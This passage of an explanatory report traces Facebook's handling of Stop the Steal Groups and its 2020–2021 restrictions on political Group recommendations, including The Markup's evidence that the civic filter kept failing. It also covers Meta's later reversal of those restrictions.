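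One link between the Groups and the riot was Amy Kremer, who confirmed on Facebook that she had helped organise the rally before it. The task force thought the Groups had made violent hatred and lies about the election seem normal, and that this had led to harm offline. It did not think the Groups had directly mobilised people for violence.

Meta said the blame lay with the people who attacked the Capitol and those who encouraged them. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* records a similar earlier statement from Facebook, which blamed the people who broke the law and the leaders who incited them. Meta spokesman Drew Pusateri told ProPublica it was "absurd" to suggest that the riot would not have happened without Facebook, and noted that Trump had repeated his claims in person near the Capitol that day.

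Pusateri was rejecting a stronger claim than the task force had made. Trump had other ways to reach his supporters, and the riot might well have happened without Facebook. But Facebook's tools could still have helped the movement grow, and the rioters' guilt has no bearing on whether the company could have slowed the movement down.

Facebook also maintained that stricter controls before 6 January would not have helped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its experience with the Patriot Party, a movement to found a new pro-Trump party after the riot, suggests otherwise. Facebook restricted the most active posters and inviters in the Groups it removed, as well as other Groups that many members of the removed Groups then joined. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force gave these measures much of the credit. It may have overstated their effect, because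 the new party also had to compete with Stop the Steal for supporters and lacked its famous backers. But if the task force was even partly right, Facebook could have done more to slow Stop the Steal in November, even if that would not have kept anyone away from the Capitol.

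## The overhaul of Groups and how long it lasted

Facebook began to tighten the rules for Groups about two months before Stop the Steal appeared. In September 2020, Alison announced in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that anyone who had run a Group that Facebook removed could not create any new Group for a time. Previously, Facebook had barred them only from creating a similar one. Members who broke the rules in a Group would need an administrator or moderator to approve everything they posted there for the next 30 days. If administrators kept approving posts that broke the rules, Facebook would remove the Group. Facebook also stopped recommending health Groups so that people would turn to authoritative sources instead, though anyone could still search for these Groups or invite friends to them.

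These rules made administrators responsible for more of the policing. That was a weak remedy for Groups whose administrators were coaching members to get around the filters, because it worked only if Facebook noticed what those administrators approved. Alison wrote that Facebook had removed about 12 million pieces of hate speech from Groups in the past year and had found 87% of them before anyone complained. But the 87% covers only hate speech that Facebook removed, and the company's own employees thought most hate speech stayed up.

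### From a quiet pause to a permanent ban

Campaigners wanted Facebook to go further. On 29 September, in Accountable Tech's *Broad Coalition Urges Facebook To #StopGroupRecs Until Election Results Are Certified* (2020), thirteen organisations demanded that Facebook stop all Group recommendations until officials had certified the results. One of them, Firefox maker Mozilla, repeated the demand in a full-page Washington Post advertisement on 20 October. Before the advertisement ran, Facebook employees told Mozilla that they were having very similar conversations among themselves. A spokesman later told Horwitz that Facebook had already stopped recommending civic Groups when the advertisement appeared.

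The public learned of the pause on 28 October, when Zuckerberg mentioned it at a Senate hearing. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Quietly Suspended Political Group Recommendations Ahead Of The US Presidential Election* reports that the company called the measure temporary but would not give a start or end date. The pause also covered new Groups on any subject, according to The Fiji Times' *Ahead of U.S. election, Facebook suspends political and new group recommendations*. Around the same time, Facebook began freezing comment threads that repeatedly set off its filters for hate speech and violence. This was a direct response to administrators who told members to put their worst remarks in comments.

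On 5 November, the day Facebook removed Stop the Steal, Zuckerberg approved more break-glass measures, including tighter restrictions on Groups with a history of bad behaviour. The company soon relaxed some of its restrictions. It does not seem to have officially lifted the pause on recommending civic Groups, because it repeated on 11 January that it was not recommending them. After the riot, Zuckerberg restored the restrictions that Facebook had relaxed and added other measures, including the wider post approval.

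On an earnings call on 27 January 2021, Zuckerberg made the ban on recommending political Groups permanent. Four days later, Horwitz reported that the ban also covered health Groups and that Facebook would not promote any Group less than 21 days old. Facebook was still freezing comment threads and might make that measure permanent too.

Before the ban, Facebook had to find harmful content in a Group to label it non-recommendable, which its software did badly. Under the ban, it only had to recognise that the Group was about politics. The 21-day wait also helped with this, because the software that identified civic Groups worked poorly on those less than two or three weeks old. Alison gave reporters a broader reason for the wait, saying that Facebook needed time to understand how a new Group would operate, according to NDTV.

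Horwitz also reported that Facebook had dissolved 40 of the 100 Groups in the August 2020 presentation. About 70 of the 100 had been non-recommendable, so Facebook left at least roughly 30 of those in place. This was consistent with its policy, but the ban therefore left many of the worst Groups with their existing members and the ability to invite more.

In March, Alison (2021) announced in *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that Facebook was extending the restrictions on civic and new Groups worldwide. When a Group started breaking the rules, Facebook would rank it lower in recommendations, show its posts lower in members' feeds and warn people who were about to join. If many of a Group's members had broken the rules or had belonged to Groups that Facebook removed, its administrators would temporarily have to approve every post. This addressed the habit of moving to a spare Group after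 a ban. Facebook would also temporarily stop repeat offenders from posting or commenting in any Group and from creating new ones.

In October 2021 Facebook went further and began to demote everything that users posted in Groups if they had broken its rules anywhere on the site. The demotion grew more severe with each violation.

Alison wrote in March that the tension Facebook had to manage was between acting on harmful Groups and letting well-run ones grow, not between its business interests and removing low-quality Groups. The previous summer, Rosen had described the same problem to colleagues as growth against integrity. His private description is more believable, because managers had asked how the restrictions would affect growth.

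### What Facebook went on recommending

The best outside test of the ban came from The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology. It paid a national panel of Facebook users to install a browser that sent it data from their feeds, including the Groups that Facebook suggested. In January 2021 The Markup reported that 12 of the 100 Groups recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists in December were political. Among the 100 recommended most often to Trump voters, nearly a quarter were political, including five of the top ten. (A heading in the article misstates this as nearly a quarter of Trump voters.) The 115 panelists who had not voted received no political recommendations.

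Some of these Groups contained the kind of talk that the ban was meant to keep out of recommendations. Facebook suggested "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024" to nearly one in five Trump voters on the panel. The Group's administrator had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol" on 30 December. In a Group for admirers of Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, someone called for Georgia's governor and secretary of state to be hanged. Facebook removed that post after The Markup asked about it.

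The journalists decided which Groups were political by reading each one's name, description, rules and, where they had access, posts. They defined "political" fairly broadly. The 12 include a fan club for the government scientist Anthony Fauci and a Group for viewers of John Oliver's comedy programme, but ten remain without those two. The panel was older, whiter and better educated than the country and had only 508 Trump voters, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all Facebook users, but they are enough to disprove a claim that Facebook had stopped.

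The Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club, the Group with 174 misinformation flags in three months, was also on the list. Facebook recommended it to 18.5% of the Trump voters. Even if the company did not recognise the Group as political, its existing rule against recommending Groups that repeatedly shared false stories should have excluded it, unless the Group's record had improved a great deal by December.

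Facebook's recommendations mostly introduced people to political Groups that their friends had not joined, which invitations from friends could not have done. When Facebook suggested a political Group to a Trump voter on the panel, one of that person's friends was a member only 1.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Biden voters. The Markup recorded suggestions rather than joins, so its data can't show how many people accepted.

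### Why the civic filter failed

Facebook started investigating the day The Markup published. Haugen later gave Congress the work logs, which The Markup obtained and described. The logs show two faults that made each other worse.

Facebook kept a list of civic Groups not to recommend. An automated test, the civic filter, put Groups on the list based only on what members had posted or viewed in the past seven days. A Group came off the list if the software classified nothing in it as political for a week. The recommendation systems relied on data stored on servers and people's devices, which in some cases was refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours. Facebook could therefore keep recommending a Group for up to two days after adding it to the list.

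Suppose there is a Group for fans of a senator, the software recognises every political post, and each refresh takes the full 48 hours.

| Date | What members post | On the civic list? | Does Facebook recommend the Group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December | A last post about the election, then recipes and family photos | Yes | No |
| 24 December | Christmas greetings, after seven days without politics | No | Not yet, because the stored data is old |
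| 26 December | More photos | No | Yes |
| 29 December | Plans for the rally on 6 January | Yes | Yes, because the stored data is old again |
| 31 December | More plans for the rally | Yes | No |

Facebook recommends this Group for five days. From 26 to 29 December the filter works as designed, classifying the Group, a senator's fan club, as non-political because its members have been talking about Christmas. From 29 to 31 December Facebook's own list classifies the Group as civic, but people still receive suggestions to join it while members are planning for the rally.

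According to the logs, the list had a "12% churn". On a list of 10,000 Groups, that would mean 1,200 changing status, although The Markup did not report the measurement period. Facebook attributed almost 90% of the political recommendation views it counted to this turnover. Faster refreshing would have shortened the overlap at the end of the example, but letting the fan club off the list was the more important fault, because the club would still have been eligible from 24 December.

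Facebook could have made the civic label permanent, and the House committee's investigators found at least one definition that did. Under that rule, the fan club would have stayed out of recommendations through Christmas. But a neighbourhood Group that argued about an election for one week could also have lost its recommendations for good. Jane Lytvynenko, a researcher at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, suspected that Facebook had been trying not to restrict too many Groups. That aim is reasonable for an ordinary product feature, but it poorly suits an emergency measure that Zuckerberg had described to Congress without any such qualification.

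The 90% figure may also overstate how much of the problem was turnover, because Facebook could count only the Groups it had recognised as political at some point, and its software missed some altogether. The filter does not explain the McEnany Fan Club either, which the separate misinformation rule should have caught.

By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated", while others were still looking for its root causes. On 10 February Facebook told Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts that "technical issues" were to blame. Markey had asked for an explanation because Zuckerberg had given him the assurance at the October hearing. He had welcomed the permanent ban but noted in a statement that Facebook had "a record of broken promises" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2021).

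### Whether the permanent ban worked better

Facebook recommended fewer political Groups after the overhaul, but it did not stop completely. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* covers February to June 2021, by which time the panel had 2,315 members. Just under a third of them received at least one recommendation for a political Group, but only one of the 100 most recommended Groups was political, down from 12 earlier. The top 100 is the fairest comparison because the journalists judged it in much the same way both times. Part of the drop may have occurred because people had less reason to seek out political Groups in spring than around a disputed election.

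Facebook replied that the political Groups The Markup had found made up just 0.2% of all those recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended more than three-quarters of them to only one person. Even at that rate, Facebook could have broken its promise to a third of the panel, because each member received so many suggestions. The panel received suggestions for more than 460,000 Groups, or about 200 per member. If 0.2% of suggestions are political, someone who sees 200 of them has a 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ chance of getting at least one, which is about 33%. This rough calculation ignores Groups suggested to several people.

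The journalists searched Group names for politicians and parties, so they almost certainly missed some political Groups. They found that Facebook had recommended 15 Groups called "Joe Biden Is Not My President", or some variation of it, to a total of 14 panelists. Facebook had already flagged two of these Groups for troubling content. Another Group on the list was the "Northern New York militia", which had 57 members and promised that "a revolution is on the way".

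Facebook also failed to fully enforce its ban on recommending health Groups. The Markup (2021) reported in May 2021 that Facebook had recommended 16 Groups and pages full of vaccine misinformation to the panel over six months. The journalists also counted 15 recommendations for Groups or pages that encouraged people to defy mask rules. One recommended Group, run by a prominent anti-vaccine campaigner, grew to more than 73,000 members in just under a year before Facebook closed it.

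### The return of political recommendations

Facebook also reduced politics in people's feeds for the next few years. It began tests in February 2021 and by July 2022 had given comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts everywhere, according to Stepanov and Gupta in *Political Content in Feeds*. Meta reversed course on 7 January 2025. "We're bringing back civic content," Zuckerberg said in a video quoted by Combs in *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*. He said people had once found politics stressful but were now asking for it again. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, added that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content. Mosseri was not talking about Groups, but Facebook had run into the same difficulty with its civic filter four years earlier.

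The change had a measurable effect on feeds, at least in Italy. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) found that average views of Facebook posts by re-elected Italian members of parliament fell by 72% under the old policy, from about 53,000 a post to 15,000, then recovered to 65% of the original level after the reversal. Because the study covered posts from politicians' accounts, it is evidence that Meta altered its ranking, but not that it altered Group recommendations.

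For Groups, the evidence is a change in the wording of Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*. In a copy saved on 9 January 2025, Meta listed only feeds and video as places on Facebook where it might recommend political content from accounts people did not follow. A copy saved in July 2026 also lists "Groups You Should Join" and the equivalent feature for pages. The later copy is marked as updated on 18 September 2025, so Meta must have added these features between January and that date, possibly on the day itself. The new wording permits recommendations that Zuckerberg had said were permanently banned, so the ban lasted less than five years. Meta does not say how often it now recommends political Groups.

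The 21-day wait and the health ban may have lapsed, but Meta has not clearly said so. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, last updated in March 2025, describes how Meta picks Groups to suggest. Meta first gathers Groups that might interest someone, such as those that friends have joined. It then removes any that fail its Community Standards, are in the wrong place or language, or have too few members, and scores the rest partly by how often people join them. Meta mentions no minimum age for Groups and no exclusion of health Groups, but the description is simplified and may leave rules out. Alison's 2021 announcement was still online in June 2026 with no note withdrawing anything, but this is weak evidence that the rules remain, because it has no note about the end of the civic ban either.

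Meta has probably dropped at least some of the demotions of October 2021. In July 2025 it removed "Content Posted by Repeat Violators of Our Policies" from its public list of material that it ranks lower, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. That entry is the closest match to the 2021 rule, though it did not mention Groups. Meta gave no reason for removing it.

Meta also cut back its automatic search for threats, hate speech and harassment in January 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to ASIS International. The researchers said some of the increase may come from people seeing and commenting on more politics, according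 to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. They did not measure Groups or recommendations, so the rise can't be attributed to the end of the civic ban. Neither can the posts that Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, collected from Facebook after the November 2026 elections. One showed a sniper on a rooftop with the caption "Vote from the rooftops", but Christopher did not report how people came across it.
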